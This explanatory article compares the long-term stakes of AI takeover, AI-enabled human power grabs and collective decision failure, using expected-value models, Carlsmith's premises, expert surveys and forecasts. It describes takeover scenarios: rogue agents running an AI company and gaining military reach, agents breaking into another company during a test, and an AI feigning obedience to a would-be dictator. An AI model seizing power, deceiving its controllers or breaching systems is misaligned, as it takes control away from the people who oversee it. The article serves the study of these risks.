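# Comparing the long-term stakes of AI takeover, human power grabs and collective decision failure

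## Three ways to lose a good long-term future

Advanced AI could leave the long-term future much worse than it might have been in at least three ways. AI systems could seize control of the world. A few people could seize it with the help of AI that obeys them. Or humanity could have far more power than ever before and choose badly, even though nobody seizes control. A small body of research tries to compare how likely each outcome is, how good the future would be after it, and how long the damage would last. Much of this work consists of essays, research notes and forum threads by philosophers and AI researchers, and most of its numbers are personal judgements.

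### The three outcomes

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of their developers and other humans. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, proposes testing for this by asking what would happen if somebody tried to stop the systems. After a takeover, even a president would have no more success than a private citizen has today against the US military.

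Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, has sketched how an AI takeover might happen. An AI company hands more and more of its work to AI agents, and a rogue group of them comes to run the company's operations and the development of its next models. By then governments and armed forces may depend completely on those models, which would put military power within the agents' reach. Steckler (2026) quotes this sketch in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* and disputes it. He considers escaped agents a serious danger but thinks overthrowing a government by force is much harder than such stories suggest.

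A *human power grab* leaves one person or a small group with illegitimate and near-total control, probably through the use of AI. For example, a head of state might replace most of his soldiers with autonomous weapons that contractors have trained to obey him rather than the law. If he lost an election, he could order them to surround the parliament. Without such weapons he would need thousands of people to go along with him, and enough of them might refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers this route and a less visible one through a company. In its invented example, a firm called Apex AI supplies the advisers and security systems for the council that oversees American AI development. By 2035 the executives of Apex and a partner firm could take over openly, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of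 the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other council members read. Some specialists worry mostly about the head of an AI laboratory and others about a head of state, according to *New 80k problem profile*, which announced the profile.

*Collective decision failure* covers the value that people lose through poor joint choices, competition or conflict in a future that nobody seizes. Suppose that AI systems do what their owners want, no one grabs power, and three large groups peacefully divide the resources within humanity's reach into equal shares. One group returns its share to nature, another builds magnificent churches, and the third fills its share with machines that produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, uses these examples to argue that each group may see the others' choices as a radical loss.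 If only one group is right about what matters, two thirds of the resources have gone to waste. If all three are wrong, the waste is larger. AI Impacts also lists the counterargument that human values may turn out to be reasonably similar.

Competition can produce the same sort of loss with less choice involved. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes AI gradually replacing human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, until voting and consumer choice no longer steer any of them. Co-author David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if every AI system faithfully served some person or group. Civilisation might still drift towards an outcome that no one wants, probably something like growth for its own sake.

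Collective failure is the hardest of the three to recognise, because life in such a world could be pleasant. In *Introducing Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) uses "common-sense utopia" for the future that most people describe when asked to imagine a perfect one. It is a society like ours, without its worst flaws and with plenty of what people already want. He thinks the gain from today's world to that utopia may be very small compared with the gain from that utopia to the best future humanity could feasibly reach. If so, people could live contentedly in the common-sense utopia for ever and still miss nearly all the value that humanity could have achieved.

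### Expected value, existential catastrophe and lock-in

The *expected value* of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A rescue plan with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 lives. A plan that is certain to save 50 people has an expected value of 50 lives, so someone choosing by expected value would pick the first plan.

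The *stakes* of an outcome for the long-term future are its probability multiplied by the share of the future's value lost if it happens. A 5% chance of losing all that value and a 50% chance of losing a tenth of it have equal stakes, 5% of the total. A mild but likely failure can therefore matter as much as a terrible but unlikely one, so the three outcomes can't be ranked by severity alone.

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys nearly all of the future's potential value. Human extinction is the clearest example, but the definition does not require anyone to die. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats the number of deaths as secondary when setting priorities. It argues that whether a takeover by misaligned AI has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction should not much change what people do now, because any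 survivors would have lost control in either case and the future would probably be much less good. Whether a human power grab is an existential catastrophe depends on what the new rulers do with the world. A common-sense utopia would be one if MacAskill is right about how far it falls short of the best possible future and if people could never move on from it.

That last condition brings in *lock-in*, a state of the world that is very likely to persist for a very long time once reached. A good constitution could be locked in as well as a bad one, but the worry is about permanent mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Dictators have so far always died, but a government run by AI systems might follow a dead ruler's values indefinitely.

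The argument for caring about these outcomes rests mainly on how long they would last. Suppose disaster A is certain to halve the quality of everyone's life for 50 years. The loss is equivalent to 25 good years for the whole world. Disaster B has only a 1% chance of happening and would make life only 10% worse, but for ten million years. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 good years, which is 400 times the loss from A. This calculation holds the population fixed, and the gap would be wider if people spread beyond Earth.

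The sum makes the ethical assumption that a good year of life counts the same whenever somebody lives it, so people who do not exist yet matter as much as people who do. *Longtermists*, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, generally accept something close to this, but others do not, and small changes to the assumption reverse the result. Suppose that each year counts for 1% less than the year before. All future years then add up to about 100 present years, and the expected loss from B shrinks to a tenth of a year. The expected loss from A is roughly 20 years, which makes A about 200 times worse than B.

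Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, and the writer Matthew Barnett argued over this in a forum thread, Barnett (2023), *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* ("EA" stands for effective altruism, the movement where much of this debate takes place, and "x-risk" for existential risk). Greenblatt thinks a yearly discount is a very bad idea because it gives practically no weight to the torture of any number of people a million years from now. He accepts that nobody can be sure of influencing events so far away, but he guesses that this doubt reduces the value of very long-run influence once, to something like 10% or 1% of its face value, rather than every year. B in the example above would then be worth between 100 and 1,000 years, still well ahead of A. Barnett disagrees about what has value. He cares less about humanity as a species than about the people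 alive now, their communities and relationships, and their current values, and he expects much of this to be gone in 100 years whether or not AI takes over.

MacAskill points out that the assumption does not commit anyone to consequentialism, the theory that only results make an act right or wrong. A person can give weight to long-term results and still accept limits on how to pursue them, or special duties to people alive today. The assumption also does not require objective moral facts. Someone who doubts that there are any can read "value" as whatever they would care about after careful reflection.

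### How the question arose

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants as much total wellbeing as possible, can focus solely on minimising existential risk. The reachable universe could support so many lives for so long that, by his estimate, cutting this risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. This rule divides futures into catastrophes and everything else, so it offers little help in choosing between two catastrophes, or between a passable future and a superb one.

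Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought existential risk to a wide readership and looked more closely at catastrophes that people survive. Ord divided lasting dystopias into three kinds: those that nobody wants, those that a small group forces on everyone else, and those that most people want even though they fall far short of what was possible. This scheme covers both human power grabs and collective failures. Most work on AI risk nevertheless continued to treat takeover by misaligned AI as the outcome to prevent, and human control as good by default.

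In a comment on 23 December 2023 in the thread with Barnett, Greenblatt remarked on how little anyone had done to test that default, and wished someone would properly investigate how much better or worse an AI takeover would be than human control. He had spent about one day on the question himself, and he guessed that people whose judgement he would defer to had spent less than three full-time years on it in total. That offhand guess leaves out work by anyone whose judgement he did not trust, but it is one of the few attempts to estimate how little research the default rested on.

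The work that followed came mostly from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In January 2025, Davidson (2025) took up Greenblatt's question in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* and leaned towards the view that human takeover would be worse. He labelled the piece a rough research note and asked for feedback. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, one reader called it "kind of embarrassing how little thought" the community had given to whether a typical human-controlled future would be good. Another replied that the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with extreme future suffering, had often discussed the matter, and that people had mostly concluded that human takeover was the lesser evil. That recollection may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check private discussions.

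*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) describes how a power grab might work, focusing on AI workforces loyal to an institution's leader, secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access to the most capable systems. MacAskill's essay series, published that August, separates Surviving, the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, from Flourishing, the value of the future if humanity does avoid one. It argues that work on Flourishing deserves priority comparable to that of work on Surviving. By September 2025, 80,000 Hours ranked extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but it knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk and one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

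Interest grew again in 2026. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, writing for himself and not for OpenAI, introduced a small team at the company that starts from the idea that concentration of power is, in the long run, the largest category of risk from AI. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November linkpost from Forethought's newsletter, estimated a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. The number combines gut estimates with a simple model that is also based on them.

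Greenblatt's figure of three years probably no longer covers all the work that bears on his question. But most of the newer work is about how people might seize power, how likely that is and how to prevent it. Davidson's rough note is still the most direct published attempt to assess whether the world would be better off after people seized power or after AI did, and its readers disagreed even about which conclusion its arguments supported.

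### Why the comparison matters

Preventing each outcome takes different work. People who want to prevent an AI takeover study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and look for ways to contain systems that don't. 80,000 Hours suggests countering human power grabs by training AI to follow the law, checking models for secret loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the best systems. MacAskill proposes addressing collective failure through work on who gets to use resources in space, the rights of digital beings, and better ways to make the decisions that will shape the world after advanced AI. Few people could do all of this well, and money spent on one kind of work can't be spent on another.

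The projects also interfere with each other. An AI developer without rivals could be more careful, but its leaders would hold enormous power. Solving alignment also helps would-be dictators, who need AI that reliably obeys. The 23% estimate applies to a world that has solved alignment. Some measures, such as audits that make it harder for humans or AIs to tamper with a model's goals, help prevent both AI takeover and human power grabs.

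The value of alignment research therefore depends partly on what people would do with the control it gives them. One commenter on Davidson's note argued that the relevant comparison is between the average world under human-controlled AI and the average world under AI control, not between the best futures each could produce. A reply added that extra research makes a difference only where alignment would otherwise have just barely failed, and that an AI that takes over in such a case is more likely than most to have kept some human values.

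## Defining the outcomes and measuring what is at stake

Comparing the average human-controlled future with the average AI-controlled one requires sorting futures into groups, so that each future counts exactly once. Three groups are enough for most purposes. AI systems seize control with probability p_A, one person or a small group seizes it with probability p_H, and nobody does with probability p_C. The three probabilities add up to 1. Each outcome also has a *conditional value*, the expected value of the long-term future given that the outcome has happened, written V_A, V_H and V_C. The expected value of the future as a whole is

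EV = p_A·V_A + p_H·V_H + p_C·V_C

In an invented example, an AI takeover and a human power grab each have a probability of 10%, which leaves 80% for a future with neither. The value of the future is 0.1 after an AI takeover, 0.2 after a human power grab and 0.3 otherwise. Its expected value is then 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.24, or 0.27.

The third group includes every future in which nobody seizes control, even one in which an engineered virus kills everyone. V_C therefore depends on more than how well people choose. Treating extinction from other causes as a fourth outcome, with its own term in the formula, would make V_C a purer measure of those choices.

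### What the values mean

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives the value 1 to a *best feasible future*, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and 0 to the extinction of all life that began on Earth. Futures can also have negative value. One commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the forum post announcing the series, argued that survival could be bad if it led to vast numbers of suffering digital minds.

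The zero point for value is hard to define. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell, defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. If aliens would otherwise have settled our region of space and done something good with it, an AI that fills the region with paperclips has negative value, because it displaces them. For such cases, MacAskill and Trammell suggest moving the zero point to the paperclip future. Human extinction without an AI successor would then have positive value, since it would leave room for the aliens.

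A conditional value also combines very different facts into one number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes catastrophes by three separate properties: whether humans survive biologically, what their civilisation can still do, and whether people have meaningful agency. It does not combine them into a score. Anyone who writes V_A = 0.1 has to, which means deciding how a comfortable life without influence compares with extinction.

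V_H is also an average. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that a permanent dictator could make the future anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending on what he wanted. A V_H of 0.2 could mean that every dictator produces a mediocre world, or that one in five produces a superb world and the others produce nothing of value.

### Power over people and power to do things

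An AI takeover requires more than powerful AI. The philosopher Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024) distinguishes power over other people from the power to get things done. A researcher who cures cancer gains more power to get things done, and so do the patients. But illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person.

The usual argument that AI systems would seek power starts from the fact that money, computers and technology help with almost any goal. Bales observes that this argument is about the power to get things done. It does not follow that humans would lose power, but he sees two ways they might. AI systems might control people to use their labour or stop them from interfering, or they might take resources that people need without controlling anyone.

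Both routes depend on further assumptions. Controlling people makes sense only for systems that are strong enough to do it, could still benefit from human work or be harmed by human resistance, and would gain more from control than from trade. Taking nearly all resources makes sense only for systems with goals so large that no amount of resources is enough. Bales considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative, so he leaves open whether powerful AI would radically disempower humanity.

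He also distinguishes three kinds of loss. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. One of these losses can occur without the others. For example, humans might keep Earth, perhaps because their weapons deter AI systems from trying to conquer it, while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. People could then live well and take orders from no one, but they would be disenfranchised because they couldn't influence nearly all of what happens.

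A future in which Earth flourishes but AI systems have taken the rest of the galaxy against people's wishes counts as an AI takeover, because the AI systems hold almost all the power. Its value could still be far from zero. Somebody who thinks a flourishing Earth contains most of what matters would rate it highly, while those who think value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use would need to know what the AI systems do with the other stars.

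Human dictatorship shows why control and value need separate estimates. If one man decides everything, humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human still shapes civilisation, even though the other eight billion people have no say. Bales also remarks that a cruel dictator losing control to AI would differ from a democracy losing it.

### Borderline cases

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar, sorts such scenarios on a two-by-two grid. One axis shows who ends up with concentrated power, from AI systems to humans, and the other shows whether anyone set out to concentrate it. Both deliberate and unplanned concentration can be fast or slow. Politicians who follow a ten-year plan to dismantle a democracy are still seeking power. If companies rush out extremely persuasive AI before anyone has a defence against it, most people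 could lose their influence within months, even though nobody intended that.

Hadshar treats both axes as spectra and expects most real cases to mix elements from across the grid. She also distinguishes a concentration of power from a *power shift*, in which many actors still share power but none of them is human. A gradual loss of human influence could end in either. The grid is useful for describing a scenario, but an expected-value calculation needs categories that don't overlap, because its probabilities have to add up to 1.

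The two power-seeking corners of the grid are easy to classify as an AI takeover and a human power grab. Gradual disempowerment, in which AI slowly displaces people, is harder to classify. If no AI system or small group seizes control, it belongs with the futures without a takeover, but some people would rather count it as an AI takeover because the result may look much the same.

The choice can greatly change the headline figures. Suppose that in a quarter of the futures without a takeover, people drift into irrelevance and the future ends up worthless. The other three quarters must then average 0.4 to give the overall V_C of 0.3. Counting the drift as AI takeover would raise p_A from 10% to 30%, cut V_A from 0.1 to about 0.03 and raise V_C to 0.4. The expected value of the whole future would still be 0.27. Two people who put the chance of AI takeover at 10% and 30% may therefore expect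 the same futures and differ only in which ones they count as takeover.

Commenters on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* discussed a related case. If digital beings get legal rights, they could soon outnumber humans so heavily that humans would in effect lose power. One reader saw this as a drawback of giving them rights, and another replied that a world full of happy digital beings could be a flourishing one. If humans grant those rights freely, nobody has seized power, so this too is a future without a takeover, and the two readers disagree about V_C.

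A few people can also gain control without a coup. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours suggested to Hadshar that stories about active power grabs might miss other important routes. For example, the executives of the fictional company Apex AI steer a council by controlling what its members read. This still counts as a human power grab if the executives hold near-total control and everyone else can no longer remove or overrule them.

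The same test applies to an elected government that entrenches itself. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for extreme concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the group must severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. None of these conditions concerns how the group first came to office. A government that wins a fair election has still carried out a power grab if it then automates the army and police so that no later vote can remove it.

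Suppose instead that a free and well-informed majority adopts a constitution that nobody can ever amend. That may be a terrible mistake, but it is a collective decision failure rather than a human power grab, because no small group has taken control. Counting entrenched governments as human power grabs raises p_H. It may also raise V_H, if governments that first came to power through elections rule more mildly than generals who took power through a massacre.

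The remaining case is a coup carried out with an AI that later takes control from the new ruler. It makes most sense to classify this by the first seizure, as a human power grab, because preventing the coup would have prevented what followed. But if the AI only pretended to obey and used the would-be dictator from the start, he never had control and the event was an AI takeover.

Classifying futures by who finally holds power would change the comparison. Suppose that rulers lose control to AI in half of human power grabs. Those futures are worth 0.1, like other AI takeovers, and the other half are worth 0.3. If we classify futures by who first seizes power, human power grabs have a probability of 10% and an average value of 0.2, as before. Classifying by the final holder lowers their probability to 5% and raises their average value to 0.3, while the probability of AI takeover rises to 15%.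 The futures are the same under both methods, but someone who used the second could easily conclude that human power grabs matter less.

### Two ways to measure the stakes

Defining stakes as probability times value lost leaves open what the loss is measured against, and the two natural answers give very different results.

The *shortfall from the ceiling* compares an outcome with a best feasible future:

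shortfall = p_i·(1 − V_i)

Here i stands for any of the outcomes. The shortfall is how much of the best feasible future's value is missing because of futures of this kind. The shortfalls of all the outcomes add up to 1 − EV, the gap between the future's expected value and the value of the best feasible future.

The *gain from prevention* compares an outcome with what would happen if people prevented it:

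gain = p_i·(W_i − V_i)

W_i is the expected value of whatever takes the outcome's place. This measure answers the more practical question of how much better the future would be, on average, if the outcome could not happen and people solved nothing else. If the remaining outcomes simply expand in proportion to fill the gap, the invented figures give these results:

| Outcome | Probability | Conditional value | Shortfall from the ceiling | Gain from prevention |
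|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.019 |
| Human power grab | 10% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Future without a takeover | 80% | 0.3 | 0.56 | −0.12 |

An AI takeover and a human power grab look almost equally bad when measured by how far the resulting future would fall short of the best one. But preventing an AI takeover would gain more than twice as much as preventing a human power grab. Most of the shortfall in either case would remain even if people prevented the takeover, because the future they got instead would also be far from the best.

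The number in the last row is negative because preventing a future without a takeover means ensuring that somebody takes over, which is worse on these figures. People who worry about collective decision failure want futures without a takeover to go better, so the useful quantity is the gain from raising V_C. An increase from 0.3 to 0.4 is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, about four times as much as preventing every AI takeover.

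The gain from preventing an outcome depends heavily on what happens instead. If better alignment stopped every AI takeover but a human power grab followed each time, the gain would be 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.1), or 0.01. If every prevented takeover led to a future that nobody seized, the gain would be 0.02. If futures under human dictators were worse than futures under AI, replacing AI takeovers with human power grabs would do harm.

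There is also reason to expect worlds rescued from catastrophe to be worse than average. Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If well run, it faces a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and would otherwise achieve 19% of the best feasible value; if badly run, it faces a 38% risk and would otherwise achieve only 1%. The average of the two values is 10%. But if people learn that they have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that their world is badly run, and the expected value of what they saved is only 1.9%. Reducing the risk is therefore worth about a fifth of what the 10% average suggests.

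MacAskill and Trammell mention an opposing argument. Computers may in principle be able to achieve far more with each calculation than they do now. That would make AI more dangerous but a good future more valuable, so worlds that narrowly avoid a takeover might have more to gain than others. MacAskill and Trammell think the first argument is stronger but call the matter debatable.

Many real decisions affect both the chance of catastrophe and the quality of the future that follows if there isn't one. Forethought separates these effects. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. An action that changes P_old to P_new and K_old to K_new changes the expected value by

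(P_new − P_old)·K_old + P_new·(K_new − K_old)

The first term is the action's *existential impact* and the second is its *trajectory impact*. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also make the future permanently 5% less valuable through authoritarian rule and a loss of diversity. The existential impact is a gain of 1% of K_old and the trajectory impact is a loss of 5%. The net loss is 4%, but someone who considered only existential risk would still choose the world government.

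### The Surviving and Flourishing model

The best-known attempt to quantify such questions uses only MacAskill's two quantities: the probability of Surviving (S) and the value of the future if we survive, which he calls Flourishing (F). MacAskill and Trammell argue that the value of the future is roughly S multiplied by F.

They begin by dividing value into what happens before 2100 and what happens afterwards. Longtermists think the second part dominates, so the model leaves out the first. The later part then splits according to whether humanity survives this century:

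EV = P(survive this century) × EV(future if it survives) + P(not survive) × EV(future if it does not)

For now, "not surviving" means that something has locked the world into a future whose value is exactly zero, so the last term drops out.

Humanity could also survive this century and perish in a later one. The next step splits the survivors according to whether they last for a much longer time, say a billion years. If nearly all value lies in the far future, a civilisation that perishes early achieves almost none of it, and that term drops out as well. This leaves

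EV ≈ P(survive this century) × P(survive later centuries, given survival in this one) × EV(future if it survives both)

MacAskill and Trammell then assume that nothing people do today affects the middle factor. The factor is then the same for every choice, so dividing by it doesn't change which choice is best, and it can be left out. They admit that the assumption isn't strictly true, but think dropping it would strengthen their case, because work that makes later centuries safer looks more like work on Flourishing than work on Surviving.

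The last step repairs the definition of survival. An AI takeover is unlikely to produce a future worth exactly zero, so a strict definition would treat even an awful takeover as survival. MacAskill and Trammell therefore count a future as near zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on the scale where a best feasible future is worth 100%. "Surviving" now means that nothing has practically guaranteed such a future. With this change the formula becomes

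EV ≈ S × F

In their main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 8%. Removing all risk of a near-zero future would raise S to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as a best feasible one would raise F to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F to just 12.5% would add as much expected value as removing all risk of a near-zero future.

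The ratio has a simple general form:

S/(1 − S) × (1 − F)/F

In the example this is 4 × 9, or 36. The ratio is the same for partial progress, such as removing 1% of the risk compared with removing 1% of the Flourishing shortfall. Comparing a one-percentage-point increase in S with the same increase in F gives a ratio of only 8 to 1. MacAskill and Trammell get ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 across the estimates of S and F they consider reasonable, and their own view gives a ratio of around 100.

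### What the ratio leaves out

The 36-to-1 figure mixes two measures of stakes. The 2 points are the gain from preventing catastrophe if the future that follows is an ordinary one, worth 10% of the ceiling. The 72 points are a shortfall from the ceiling. If both risks are measured as shortfalls, the risk of not surviving accounts for about 20 points, and the ratio falls to 3.6 to 1. Preventing catastrophe would recover only 2 of those 20 points by itself. Recovering the other 18 would also require raising the value of the future to the ceiling.

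The original comparison is still reasonable, because preventing extinction leaves people with whatever future they would otherwise have had. But the comparison is between removing a risk and reaching an outcome that, by definition, people should expect to beat only once in 10,000 tries. A more modest improvement in F, from 10% to 20%, would gain 8 points, four times as much as removing the risk.

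The ratio also depends on how good the best feasible future would be. Suppose someone decides that it would be twice as good as they had thought, while their view of what will probably happen stays the same. F falls from 10% to 5%, and with S still at 80% the ratio rises from 36 to 76, even though no catastrophe has become less likely or less severe. The gains from preventing AI takeovers and human power grabs would both halve on the new scale, so the comparison between them would not change.

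For comparing kinds of takeover, the larger problem is how the model classifies them. If an AI takeover leads to a future worth 10%, that is a hundred times the near-zero threshold, so it counts as survival and lowers F, and preventing the takeover counts as work on Flourishing. But a human power grab that leads to a worthless future counts as a failure to survive. So does a permanent common-sense utopia, for anyone who thinks it would realise less than a thousandth of what was possible.

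With the earlier invented figures, the model's result depends on which outcomes make up each average. If every AI takeover leads to a future worth exactly 0.1, and the other outcomes also stay above the threshold, S is 100% and F is 27%. The model then has no risk left to remove, even though preventing AI takeovers would still gain almost 2 points. If instead nine in ten AI takeovers lead to worthless futures and one in ten leads to a best feasible future, V_A is still 0.1, but S drops to 91%, F rises to about 30%, and Flourishing has about 24 times the scale of Surviving.

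MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge in a footnote that splitting AI takeovers and coups between S and F can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found that line very blurry. They think that a future after the loss of human control would not have a value near zero, and that some people should work on improving it.

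## Estimating how likely each outcome is

Neither an AI system nor a human has ever taken over the whole world, so researchers can't calculate p_A or p_H from past cases. Instead, they break an argument for the outcome into steps and multiply their probabilities, survey experts or practised forecasters, or work through scenarios and judge how likely the outcome seems. Estimates for AI takeover and closely related disasters range from below 1% to 80%, partly because people are answering different questions.

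### Multiplying the steps of an argument

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people and resources would let them do. His argument that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 has six premises. He gave each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

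1. People become able to build such systems at an affordable cost: 65%.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
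6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises multiply to about 5%, though in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The first five premises describe an AI takeover, and their probabilities multiply to 5.4%. The sixth is about how good the future would be afterwards, so it belongs in V_A rather than p_A.

Listing the premises helps people find out where they disagree. Someone who doubts that powerful AI is coming and someone who thinks alignment will be easy might both arrive at 2%, but different evidence should change their minds. The list also makes the estimate easy to update, though changing only some of the premises may mislead. Someone who now regards the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets 9.9%. But if powerful AI arrives sooner than Carlsmith expected, people have less time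 to learn how to align it, so the probabilities of the later premises should probably go up as well.

Small errors also compound. Someone who sets each of the six probabilities a tenth too low will get about half the right answer. Splitting the argument into more steps can also lower the estimate, because few people are willing to call any step nearly certain. Six steps at 80% each give 26%. If the same person splits every step in two and again gives each one 80%, the result is 7%, even though the argument hasn't changed.

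The product also covers only one route to AI takeover. AI could take over even if the third premise is false, for example because a careless company skips safety methods that work well and cost little. Carlsmith's figure therefore underestimates the total probability of AI takeover, unless he set the probabilities of some premises too high. People can also choose the six numbers to fit a total they already believe.

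### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A year earlier the median was 5%.

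Opinion may have changed less than the doubling suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their answers. Across the three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred researchers had answered below 10% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

The mean answer to the main question was 18.3%, nearly double the median, because a minority gave very high figures. About a quarter of researchers gave at least 25%. The mean is arguably better for an expected-value calculation. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, averaging their probabilities gives the overall probability, whereas the median would be the same whether the most worried researchers said 30% or 90%.

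Neither figure is exactly p_A. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would count towards the survey's total, although no AI system would have taken over. A takeover that left people comfortable might not count, if respondents didn't consider the disempowerment severe. Newspapers have often simplified the question further. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls that headlines about the 2023 round all gave some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, leaving out disempowerment.

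The wording of the question also affects the estimates. One version covers only catastrophes that result from humans' inability to control advanced AI, which is closer to AI takeover. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median for this version was 10%, against 5% for the general question. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, since a catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of catastrophe from AI. AI Impacts randomly gave each person one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the narrower wording evidently made the danger seem greater. The effect can be far larger on other topics. In the latest round, researchers gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they didn't give an even chance of being able to automate every occupation until 2098.

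A common objection to these surveys is that worried people are more likely to answer them. Only about 10% of those invited responded in the latest round. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds mainly with evidence from 2023, when the response rate was 15%. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it also shows that the result includes guesses from many people who have hardly considered the subject. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less than before. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

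Agreement between surveys isn't always independent confirmation. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. He warns that the models' answers probably echo their training data, which include polls of experts. Human experts read those polls too, so the polls may also explain some of the agreement among experts.

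Forecasting tournaments are meant to improve on surveys by choosing participants for their accuracy and having them debate one another. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median *superforecaster*, someone with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI specialist gave 3%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

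The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, now surveys a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that an AI-caused catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

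| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. Estimating a single probability for 2100 therefore requires judging how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought them equally likely, and ruled out everything in between, would get 6%.

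These figures are based on deaths, so they can't serve as estimates of p_A. A bloodless takeover would not count, while a disaster that killed slightly more than 800 million people would, even if the survivors stayed in charge and rebuilt their civilisation.

A forecaster's record also helps less here than it does elsewhere. People who predict elections find out within months whether they were right, and can learn from their mistakes. A forecast of AI takeover could be scored only once it was too late to use the result. The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about smaller events that could happen sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would test those forecasts, but someone could be right about it and still be wrong about AI takeover.

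### Personal judgement and scenarios

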